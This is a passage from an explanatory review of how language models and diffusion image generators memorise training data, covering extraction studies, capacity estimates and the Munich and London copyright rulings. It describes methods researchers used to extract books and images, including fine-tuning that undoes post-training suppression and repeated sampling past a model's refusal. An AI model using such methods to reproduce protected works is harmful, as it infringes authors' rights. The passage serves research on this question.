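 but the reply narrows what extraction can prove about sources. A high score shows that the model trained on this text or something very close to it. It does not show which copy the model learned from, so a newspaper could not use it to distinguish its own website from the many pages that quote it.

### Why a failed extraction proves nothing

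As the recipe example showed, a passage can be in the weights even if nobody can extract it. A passage that fails the matched comparison may also be in the weights, in a form that this prompt and scoring method do not detect.

Cooper and colleagues find that 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* passes the test for memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B. They calculate that, with a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could be almost certain of obtaining only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. The researchers therefore propose to call a text extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and someone could also obtain it with a realistic number of attempts.

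Post-training further widens the gap between what a model retains and what it outputs. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared two published versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books. It measured the share of a book's words that fell within matching runs of at least five words, collected over many outputs. This share reached 92 per cent for the base model and between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. After further fine-tuning on novels by a different author, it rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Those novels could not have supplied the missing text, so most of it must have stayed in the weights even though the instruction-tuned version appeared to have lost it.

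### How many bits a model can hold

Showing that particular passages are in the weights does not say how much of the corpus is. Morris and colleagues measure the total in bits, using the link between prediction and compression. A text to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode with that model's help, so good predictions make for short encodings. They then divide what a model knows about a text into two parts. Generalisation is what anyone with a good knowledge of the language and subject could predict. Unintended memorisation is whatever the model knows beyond that about this text in particular. In simplified form,

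memorised bits = log₂ (p(text) in the model ÷ p(text) in a reference model)

with negative results counted as zero. The reference model stands in for general knowledge. In the earlier example of the lentil soup recipe, the model gave each of 120 tokens a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for similar unseen recipes. If a reference model also gives 0.3, the model has memorised one bit per token, or 120 bits.

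To measure the most a model can hold, the team trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. As the team added sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's weights). A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough to specify some 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

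The paper mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the same constant applied, its capacity would be

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

and the average over the corpus would be

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

For a 120-token recipe, this comes to 0.23 bits, which would make the recipe as a whole about 17 per cent more probable than a similar one from outside the corpus. No test could detect this difference in a single recipe. The true average for individual passages should be lower, because grammar and general knowledge also use some of the model's capacity.

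The bits-per-parameter constant is much less certain than the arithmetic. The random-sequence experiments used models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so even the largest was several hundred times smaller than the model in the example. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a similar method on two-layer models that had to learn random answers to four-token questions. They found about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would reduce the average to 0.0004 bits per token. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter. All these values are small compared with the 16 or 32 bits a computer uses to store a weight, and all imply that the average passage leaves very little behind, but they do not establish a figure for a large commercial model.

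Knowing a model's capacity is also not enough to predict how the model will use it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then memorised less of each passage as they began to rely on shared patterns. Song and Ye found that some models with ample room to memorise a table of arithmetic learned the general rule straight away, because learning the rule took fewer passes through the data than memorising a table of random answers of the same size.

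### Why the average misleads

A corpus average is a poor guide because models memorise some passages more readily than others. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reported that the chance of extracting a passage rises with the size of the model, the number of copies in the corpus and the length of the prompt. Each effect has a plausible explanation. A larger model can store a passage while disturbing others less. Every copy pushes the model's weights in the same direction. A longer prompt narrows down which text to continue, since a few ordinary words could begin thousands of passages, but 200 tokens of a novel usually belong to one book.

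Later work has confirmed the first two effects. Hayes and colleagues found that the greedy extraction rate on the Enron emails rose from 0.76 per cent for the one-billion-weight Pythia model to 3.07 per cent for the 12-billion-weight one. For phone numbers that occur repeatedly in Pythia's corpus, the rate rose with the number of repetitions. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their training text. As they enlarged the corpus, the extraction rate for training text fell until it nearly equalled the rate for unseen text, and at that point they attribute every successful extraction to generalisation. This suggests that duplication explains much of the extraction seen elsewhere, but their models were small, so it does not show that a large model retains nothing from text that appears only once in its training data.

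The unevenness of memorisation is clearest with books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books had been memorised by 14 base models whose weights are public. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost completely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book's first chapter, it reproduced nearly the whole book.

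Llama 3.1 70B also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it can store an average of 0.017 bits per training token. The Harry Potter book has around 80,000 words, or roughly 105,000 tokens, so its even share would be about 1,800 bits. If general knowledge alone gave each token a probability of 0.3, reciting the book would take another 1.7 bits per token, or about 180,000 bits in all. That is about a hundred times the book's even share but less than a millionth of the model's estimated capacity, so the model has room for many complete books despite its low average per token.

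Commercial systems also retain long passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four systems on sale in 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book closely and came in the right order. Their best runs recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They also recovered more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. Most of the experiments, however, recovered 10 per cent or less of a book. The team had also chosen mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so the share recovered from an average book would presumably be lower.

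The figures are not a fair ranking of the four systems, because the team used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its figure of 4.0 per cent (still about 3,200 words) mostly reflects when it refused. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems' training data ended, and none of them produced even a rough match for its opening. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it used the right characters and events but reproduced no passage long enough to count.

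Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on some books could make it reproduce text from others that it did not normally produce. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books by 47 authors, without deliberately giving them any of the books' text to continue. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models reproduced on average 48.5 per cent of the words in books by other authors, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had much the same effect, but computer-generated stories had very little. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on prose like that in the pretraining corpus lets a model retrieve what it learned there.

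The 48.5 per cent figure calls for the same caution as the result for 10-token suffixes on Wikipedia. It counts any run of five or more matching words in any of 100 outputs per excerpt, and 76.6 per cent of the covered words lie in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6 per cent lie in runs of more than 50, or roughly 3 per cent of the text. Cooper and colleagues list the study among those that rely on sequences too short to separate memorisation from predictability. The study's researchers compared their results with unrelated books to estimate chance matches, but a fairer control would be a new novel by the same author that was not in the models' training data. The long runs are much harder to dismiss as chance. For GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

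Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on the website Goodreads tended to have higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This fits the effect of duplication, because popular books appear in more quotations, reviews and unauthorised copies, although popularity is only a rough measure of the number of copies. Scattered quotations are probably only part of the explanation. The team searched two web corpora, containing more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for the longest passages recovered from each book. Of the passages longer than 150 words, about 90 per cent had no exact match, and 13 per cent had none even when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. But 80 of the 81 books are in at least one of two well-known collections of pirated books, which suggests that the models trained on complete copies. The three models also tended to reproduce the same words from the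 same books, which is consistent with the data mattering more than the design of the model.

### What would settle how much is retained

The best evidence would come from a developer that planned the test before training. It would first group documents with their near-duplicates, because removing one copy of a speech changes little if fifty others remain. It would then leave out some groups at random and include others once, ten times or a hundred times. Random choice would make the seen and unseen documents comparable, so the developer wouldn't need to find a similar unseen text, such as a later book by the same author. After training, the developer could score every group and express the difference in bits.

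*Train Once, Answer All* shows that one training run can include many experiments of this kind, at least for a model with about a billion weights. The main obstacle for the largest models is that outsiders usually lack both the training corpus and the probabilities the model gives to each token, which the developer has.

Adding up the results for separate documents would still give only a minimum. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independently drawn documents, the bits memorised about each one add up to no more than the bits memorised about the whole set, because some information concerns several documents together. A set of curves, one for each model size, showing how many bits the model retains about a passage as the number of copies grows, would be more useful than a single total. Most of the corpus consists of passages that occur only once, and the book studies reveal least about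 these.

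## Why image generators copy some training images and not most

Researchers have to measure how much a text model retains, but for image generators they can also calculate that a perfectly trained model could only output its training images. Real generators mostly produce new pictures, so researchers need to explain how a generator can produce anything new and why it still copies a few training images.

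### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that a program has added to its training images. In simplified form,

noisy image = clean image + σ × random noise

where the noise level σ varies from one example to the next. At a low level the picture looks grainy, and at a high level nothing of it is visible. Training reduces the squared error of the network's prediction.

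Subtracting the noise from a noisy image gives the clean image, so predicting the noise also predicts the clean image. Usually many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the guess with the lowest squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is. At high noise levels this average is a blur, like thousands of faces laid on top of one another.

The score is the direction in which noisy images become more probable most quickly, and it points from the noisy image towards that average:

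score = (best guess of the clean image − noisy image) ÷ σ²

To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise, changes the image slightly in the direction of the score, lowers the noise level and runs the network again. Fifty such steps are common. The early steps determine the layout and the later ones add detail.

### Why a perfect model could only copy

Training uses no pictures except those in the training set. The clean images that could lie behind a noisy one are therefore simply the training images, and the best guess is a weighted average of them:

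best guess = w₁ × image₁ + w₂ × image₂ + … + wₙ × imageₙ

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ [exp(−d₁² ÷ 2σ²) + … + exp(−dₙ² ÷ 2σ²)]

Here dᵢ is the distance between the noisy image and training image i, and wᵢ is the probability that the noisy image came from it. Putting this best guess into the formula for the score gives the empirical score. A network that computed this score exactly would have the lowest possible training error.

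Suppose the training set has only two one-pixel images, black with brightness 0 and white with brightness 1, and the noisy pixel has a brightness of 0.6. At a noise level of σ = 1, the weights are 0.475 for black and 0.525 for white, so the best guess, their weighted average, is a mid-grey. At σ = 0.1, white has a weight of 0.99995. As the noise level falls, the weighted average approaches the nearest training image.

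Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop that occurs when a model follows the empirical score exactly. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image receives more weight and the score pulls the picture towards it more strongly. The process always ends on an exact training image. They conclude that any originality must come from a failure to learn the empirical score, and that this failure must be useful, since the results look like sensible pictures, not noise.

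### A window before copying begins

One reason networks don't reach the empirical score is that training stops too early. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with about four million weights on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 × 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 faces and checked them for quality and copying. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

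Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many faces were in the training set. Copying began at about 300n steps, where n is the number of training faces. Between these two points, the network produced good faces that were not copies.

| Training faces (n) | Good images from | Copying from | Safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps | None |
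| 1,000 | 100,000 steps | 300,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 100,000 steps | 3,000,000 steps | 2,900,000 steps |

The window closes where 300n equals 100,000, at about 333 faces. With a smaller training set, copying starts before the images are any good.

Copying began later with more training faces, in proportion to n, even when the team used the whole training set at every step. After a given number of steps, all the networks had then seen each of their faces equally often, so seeing each face less often can't explain the delay. The team instead explains it by dividing the empirical score into a smooth part, which is much the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, made up of sharp pulls towards individual training faces. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more training faces.

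Networks with more weights reached both points sooner, in the same proportion, so the training-set size at which the window closes hardly changed. But the experiments covered only networks of 1 to 16 million weights, and the step counts depend on the training method. In tests on artificial data with Adam, the method most developers use, the same two stages appeared after far fewer steps. A network can also be too small to store all the sharp pulls, however long it trains. This may be why, with 32,768 faces, the errors on training and unseen faces were still close after 11 million steps, although under the 300n rule copying should have begun at about 9.8 million.

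### What two separately trained models agree on

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested whether what a network learns instead of the empirical score depends on the particular training images. They removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs, then trained two networks on sets from it that had no picture in common. They started both networks from the same random noise and compared the resulting images.

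With 1 to 100 training images each, the two networks produced near-copies of images in their own sets, so their pictures differed. With 1,000 each, the pictures resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000 each, the networks produced almost the same face, which was not in either set. Copying could hardly explain the match, because the networks had trained on different photographs. With sets this large, the networks also removed noise equally well from training photographs and unseen ones.

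Image generators go through an intermediate stage between copying training images and producing original ones. In the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) sorts generated images by how close they are to the training set and to other generated images. Near this transition, networks produce some "spurious" images, which recur even though they match no training image, so an image that a generator keeps producing is not necessarily a copy. Pham also finds that larger networks need more training images before they stop copying.

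Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, ask what the agreement between two networks proves. They analyse very simple linear models that can be solved exactly, with data that varies equally in every direction except one, where it varies more. In photographs, that direction might be lighting or pose. If the variance in the special direction is 1 + β times the variance in the others, a model begins to pick it out only when

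number of images ÷ number of pixels > 1 ÷ β²

For β = 0.5 and images of 1,024 pixels, a model needs more than 4,096 training images to learn the main way in which the images vary. By Maillard and Goldt's formula, the outputs of two separately trained models would already have a similarity of about 0.94 at that point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models can therefore agree almost completely while both miss the main variation, because agreement depends on all 1,024 directions together and one direction makes little difference to the total. Maillard and Goldt also find that models agree before they learn the main variation in networks trained on real images and in the data from the original experiment.

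This analysis does not weaken the evidence against copying, because two networks with no training images in common still converge. It does weaken the further claim that they have converged on the true range of human faces, since both could be leaving out the same unusual faces. The test also provides little evidence about any single unusual photograph, because one image in 100,000 could have its own effect without much changing the average similarity.

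### New images from local patches

Kamb and Ganguli go further and predict the individual pictures that a network will produce. They study convolutional networks, a common design for image processing. Such a network updates each pixel based only on the area around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. It therefore cannot compute the empirical score, which requires comparing the whole picture with whole training images.

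They worked out the best that a network with these limits could do. The formula looks almost the same as before, except that each pixel now has its own set of weights:

weight of a training patch = the probability that the neighbourhood around this pixel came from that patch

The patch may come from anywhere in any training image, so one part of the picture can become more like the corner of one photograph while another part becomes more like the middle of a second. With 1,000 training images and a picture made of 16 regions, one source image could be chosen for each region in 1,000¹⁶, or 10⁴⁸, ways. Most of these combinations would not fit together, because neighbouring patches must agree where they overlap, but the rest still allow a huge number of new pictures.

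Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by setting one quantity, the size of the neighbourhood at each noise level, and then calculating what a trained network would draw from a given piece of noise. On four sets of small images, the calculation explained a median of 94 to 96 per cent of the pixel variation in the picture the network produced. The theory also explains why image generators draw extra limbs, a well-known fault. The neighbourhoods are small in the late stages, so the rule for drawing one patch of trouser leg doesn't take account of how many legs the picture already has.

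The match fell to about 77 per cent for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. Modern text-to-image generators rely on attention, so patches probably explain only part of their behaviour. The theory may still explain why the separately trained networks drew the same face. Their two training sets, of 100,000 portraits each, had no photograph in common but must have contained very similar patches of cheek, hair and background.

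Early stopping and local patches are compatible explanations. As *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) points out, a network's design determines which functions it can compute, and training selects one of them.

### Copies from released generators

Taken literally, the 300n rule implies that a generator with 160 million training images could train for 48 billion steps before it copied any of them. That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates from tiny grey images of faces, but together with the other experiments it suggests that a very large training set should prevent copying. This holds for most images, though two early studies of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator with public weights, found some that it had copied.

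Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, took 9,000 random captions from the training data, generated a picture from each and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 170 pictures, or 1.88 per cent, scored above 0.5 on a similarity measure designed to detect copies, and in that group they found a good deal of copying. The copying was often partial. For example, one particular sofa appeared about a fifth of the time when a prompt included the words "Canvas Wall Art Print". None of the 9,000 pictures matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt. The search covered less than 0.6 per cent of the training data, so it must have missed copies of other images, but some of the pictures that scored above 0.5 may not be copies.

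Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a much stricter standard and looked where copying was most likely. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Pictures made from different noise normally differ, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images, because a spurious picture of the kind Pham describes would also recur. They confirmed 94 copies by pixel distance and 109 when they included near-copies identified by eye, or roughly one for every 3,200 captions. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person.

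These numbers do not measure the share of the training set that Stable Diffusion has memorised. The team tried only captions with many duplicates, which raises the rate, but counted only near-exact copies of the whole picture, which lowers it. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that such searches depend on outside help, including known captions and access to the training images.

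Most of the extracted images had at least 100 copies in the training set. An image with 100 copies counts 100 times in the formula for the best guess, and training uses it 100 times as often as an image with one copy. The effect depends on having more copies than other images. Somepalli and colleagues point out that duplicating every image 1,000 times would leave the model unchanged if the number of training steps stayed the same. In their data, a random training image had 11.6 copies on average, while training images that generated images matched very closely had 34.1.

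Image generators can also copy images that are not duplicated. Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a Google generator with two billion weights, on the 500 training images least like any others. It reproduced three, each of which appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion, with 890 million weights, reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images. The team attributes the difference to Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller training set. Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images, which they consider a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. That comparison is weaker because the 350,000 captions used for Stable Diffusion included those of many images with fewer duplicates.

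Copying is easier to find in smaller models, but false matches are also more likely. The team trained 16 networks, each on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and generated about a million images. When they searched for pairs that were close in pixel distance, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images at once. They therefore counted an image as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the others nearest to it. With this rule, which serves the same purpose as the controls in tests of text, they found 1,280 copied training images, about 2.5 per cent of the set.

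### How a caption sets off a copy

A caption can have much the same effect as a smaller training set, because the best guess then averages only over the training images that fit the caption. If a caption is so specific that it belongs to a single image, the average contains just that image, even when the input is pure noise. Consistent with this, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* that captions matter about as much as duplicates. In their experiments, models without captions often copied nothing, while copying was common in models with them. Varying the captions during training reduced copying.

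Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, follow what happens at each step. Text-to-image generators usually make two guesses, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

combined guess = guess without prompt + g × (guess with prompt − guess without prompt)

A typical value of g is 7.5. At the first step, the guess without the prompt is close to the average of all the training images. For a memorised caption, the guess with the prompt is already close to the training image. If a point in the picture has a brightness of 0.5 in the average and 0.6 in the training image, the combined guess is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, far above the training image's 0.6. (Stable Diffusion does this with a compressed version of the picture, not with pixels.) This exaggerated guess goes into the input for the next step, where the guess without the prompt also starts to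 move towards the training image. Once both guesses match that image, there is no difference left to exaggerate, and the output is a copy of it.

The researchers tested this account on 446 captions from an existing list of suspected copies, generating 20 pictures from each with Stable Diffusion v1.4. For 135 captions, at least one picture closely matched the training image. In these cases, the guess with the prompt was nearer to the training image from the first step onwards. The other 311 captions produced no close match, so even captions suspected of causing copying often fail to do so in 20 attempts.

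The way Stable Diffusion v1.4 processes short prompts makes the problem worse. Its text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image network, always produces 77 sets of numbers, one for each position in the text. If a prompt is shorter, the software fills the empty positions by repeating the marker for the end of the text. The encoder's training had made that marker a summary of the whole prompt. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) observes that all the captions known to cause copying have fewer than 40 tokens, so the image network receives more than 30 near-duplicates of the same summary.

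To see which positions mattered, they blanked out some of them and compared the new picture with the one from the full prompt. The similarity was 0.42 when they blanked out the words and kept the end marker and its repeats, but 0.04 when they kept only the words. Filling the empty positions with a neutral symbol and blanking out the original end marker suppressed most of the copying without making the pictures worse. Stable Diffusion v2.1, which doesn't fill prompts with repeats of the end marker, makes far fewer exact copies. But it also differs in other ways, including its encoder, so the blanking experiments are better evidence for the cause.

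These changes to the prompt don't alter the weights, so an image that v1.4 no longer outputs after the repair is still as much a part of the image network as before. Similarly, the fine-tuned language models still held passages that they no longer output. Researchers disagree about whether a network that has memorised images "contains" them, a question that also arose in Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Kim and No also note that nobody has yet examined newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, as systematically for copying.

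### Differences without copies

All these counts depend on what a generator outputs. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, look instead at whether a network handles its training images differently from similar unseen ones, which they call structural memorisation. They add the same amount of noise to training images and to unseen images, have the network restore both, and calculate

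relative gap = (error on unseen images − error on training images) ÷ error on training images

If the error is 0.10 on training images and 0.12 on unseen ones, the gap is 20 per cent. Every model and data set tested showed a gap, including generators that perform well. It grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets, and was widest at intermediate noise levels. With very heavy noise, the best guess for any picture is close to the overall average, while with very light noise the picture is still clear, so having trained on it gives little advantage.

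The generated pictures are also biased towards the training set. At each stage of generation, Kaiser and Kollmann compared the network's current estimate of the picture with the most similar training images and the most similar unseen images of the same class, using a separate network to judge similarity. With longer training and larger networks, the estimates became more similar to both kinds of image, but the similarity to training images grew faster. Checking only whether the pictures were becoming more realistic would not have revealed this bias.

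A minority of the training images could account for most of an average gap, so the gap does not show that the network has memorised every one. In experiments on CIFAR-10, which are more informative about individual pictures, Nasr and colleagues compared networks that had trained on a given picture with networks that had not, and used the difference in error to decide whether a new network had trained on it. They correctly identified 71 per cent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the unseen ones, whereas the extraction experiment had recovered just 2.5 per cent of the set. Identification worked best at intermediate noise levels. The success rate rose from 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as the quality of the networks improved.

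When researchers write that diffusion models "don't memorise", they usually mean that the models don't copy training images. A network can memorise a picture by the standard of a matched comparison without ever reproducing it. In one training run by Bonnaire and colleagues, the errors on training and unseen faces were nearly the same at first, and the network had memorised little by either standard. The errors then began to separate, and copies appeared only later. A network may therefore have learned something specific about its training images even if training stops before the first copy.

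The size of this difference is still unknown for large text-to-image generators. Kaiser and Kollmann tested only models that take a class label, such as a type of animal, on standard research datasets. Their results don't settle whether the difference would be larger or smaller in a generator trained on the web. A larger training set narrows it, but dividing the same images into more classes widened it, and a detailed caption is in effect a very narrow class. The results also don't show how well a growing bias towards the training set predicts copies in the finished pictures.

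## Whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it

In November 2025, a judge in London, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, found that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of the Getty Images photographs it had learned from. About a week later, the Regional Court in Munich found that the models behind ChatGPT contained the lyrics of nine German songs they had learned from.

A copy inside a model can infringe copyright even if no user ever sees it. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that, under American law, a company that moves a model's weights to a new server would also be copying any novel the weights contain. Both worked on the study that found almost all of one Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

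### Song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of songs including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests.

The court agreed that the lyrics were in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, it considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over many weights, because the model could still output them in recognisable form. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100 per cent. Reproducing a whole lyric requires probabilities this high. A 200-token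 lyric has a 13 per cent chance of being reproduced in full if the average probability per token is 99 per cent, and an 82 per cent chance if it is 99.9 per cent.

*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found that lyrics had been reproduced both in the model and in its output. German law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, or automated analysis. The court accepted that this exception covered the preparation of the training data, but not the lyrics that remained in the model. It largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

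### Photographs and Stable Diffusion

Getty had also complained about the training of Stable Diffusion, but it did not pursue that claim to trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining claim relied on British law, which prohibits importing or distributing an "infringing copy", including an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

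Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a model is not exempt merely because it consists of data. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy although it held the work only briefly. In the passage quoted by Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, Smith contrasts that chip with Stable Diffusion, which had never stored Getty's works. Training on the photographs had changed the model's weights, but in her view that did not make the model an infringing copy.

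Nobody asked Smith to decide whether Stable Diffusion had memorised particular photographs. According to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty acknowledged that the weights do not store or reproduce the training images. This was a large concession, since Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues had already recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). Their result does not contradict Smith's finding about Getty's works, but it means her judgment cannot be taken as proof that the model stores no training images.

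Lemley and Cooper quote the judgment's statements that the weights do not directly store the pixels of billions of images and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. Both statements are true, but the model could still have memorised some images, especially photographs with many duplicates in the training set.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The laws in the two cases differed less than the outcomes. The EU's copyright directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form" (quoted in Szpunar's 2026 opinion for the EU's Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). British law similarly covers storage in any medium by electronic means, according to A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. Neither rule requires the copy to look like an ordinary file. In the British case, Getty also had to show that an imported article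 was an infringing copy, but weights that stored a photograph would probably have met that requirement.

The difference in evidence explains more. The Munich court had ChatGPT outputs that matched the songs in the case, while Smith had a concession that the photographs were not in the weights. If Getty had shown that the model could reproduce one of its photographs almost exactly from a short caption, Smith would have had to explain how it could do this without storing the photograph in some form. If ChatGPT had written only new songs in a similar style, the Munich court would have had no recognisable lyrics to base its finding on.

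The courts also viewed weights differently. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI* (2025) quotes the judgment, in which Smith describes the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learnt in training and treats this as a reason they are not a copy. The Munich court looked at what the model could output. This difference was not necessarily decisive in either case, but it would matter if a claimant brought strong evidence of extraction to an English court.

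American courts have not yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a particular book that it can recite. Judges have dismissed broader claims that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything it was trained on, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called one such claim nonsensical. The US Copyright Office has said that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, although Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no cases for this.

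### Memory or retrieval

A chatbot can also reproduce an article that its model has never memorised. If the software searches the web and adds the article to the prompt, the model only has to copy it from there, as in the "repeat after me" test. The output is then evidence that the search system found the article, but not that the model's weights contain a copy of it.

*Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, Srinivas and Vinu's (2026) commentary on *ANI v OpenAI*, takes its title from this distinction and describes a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. The decision, by Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court, was the first in India to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright.

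Retrieval is also central to *Like Company v Google*, a case that a Hungarian court referred to the Court of Justice about news articles and Google's Gemini chatbot. In an opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice to focus on the chatbot's use of articles found online. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles.

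Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He considered "the trained model in itself" under a heading stating that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction. That heading is closer to the Munich court's position, but it also covers training and the stages before it, so it does not by itself commit him to the view that a finished model is a reproduction. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court, which could also decide the case without answering the questions about training.

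### The argument that the work is in the weights

Before the Munich court ruled, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) had defended a similar position on American law in *The Files are in the Computer*. They say that a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that work from the model. They treat an output that reproduces the work as only a symptom of memorisation, because any words the prompt did not supply must have come from the weights, and training must have put them there.

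The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI by saying that a toothpick infringes copyright too, because anyone who measures it in the right units and converts the result into English can "find" a Times article on it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information is in the instructions for measuring the toothpick. But when GPT-4 continues a Times article for hundreds of words, it supplies text that the prompt did not contain.

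They also argue that weights can be a copy even if nobody can read them. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that perforated player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, because they were parts of a machine and people did not read them as sheet music. But Congress brought the rolls under copyright law the following year, and the present statute covers works that people can perceive only with a machine, such as digital photographs.

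Cooper and Grimmelmann's answer to the claim that models learn only patterns would also apply to Smith's reasoning. In the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, "regarded" follows "widely", which is a pattern. A model that learns enough patterns as specific as this one has learned the novel. This explains convincingly how a model can hold a text, but Cooper and Grimmelmann say that it does not force courts to reach any particular result.

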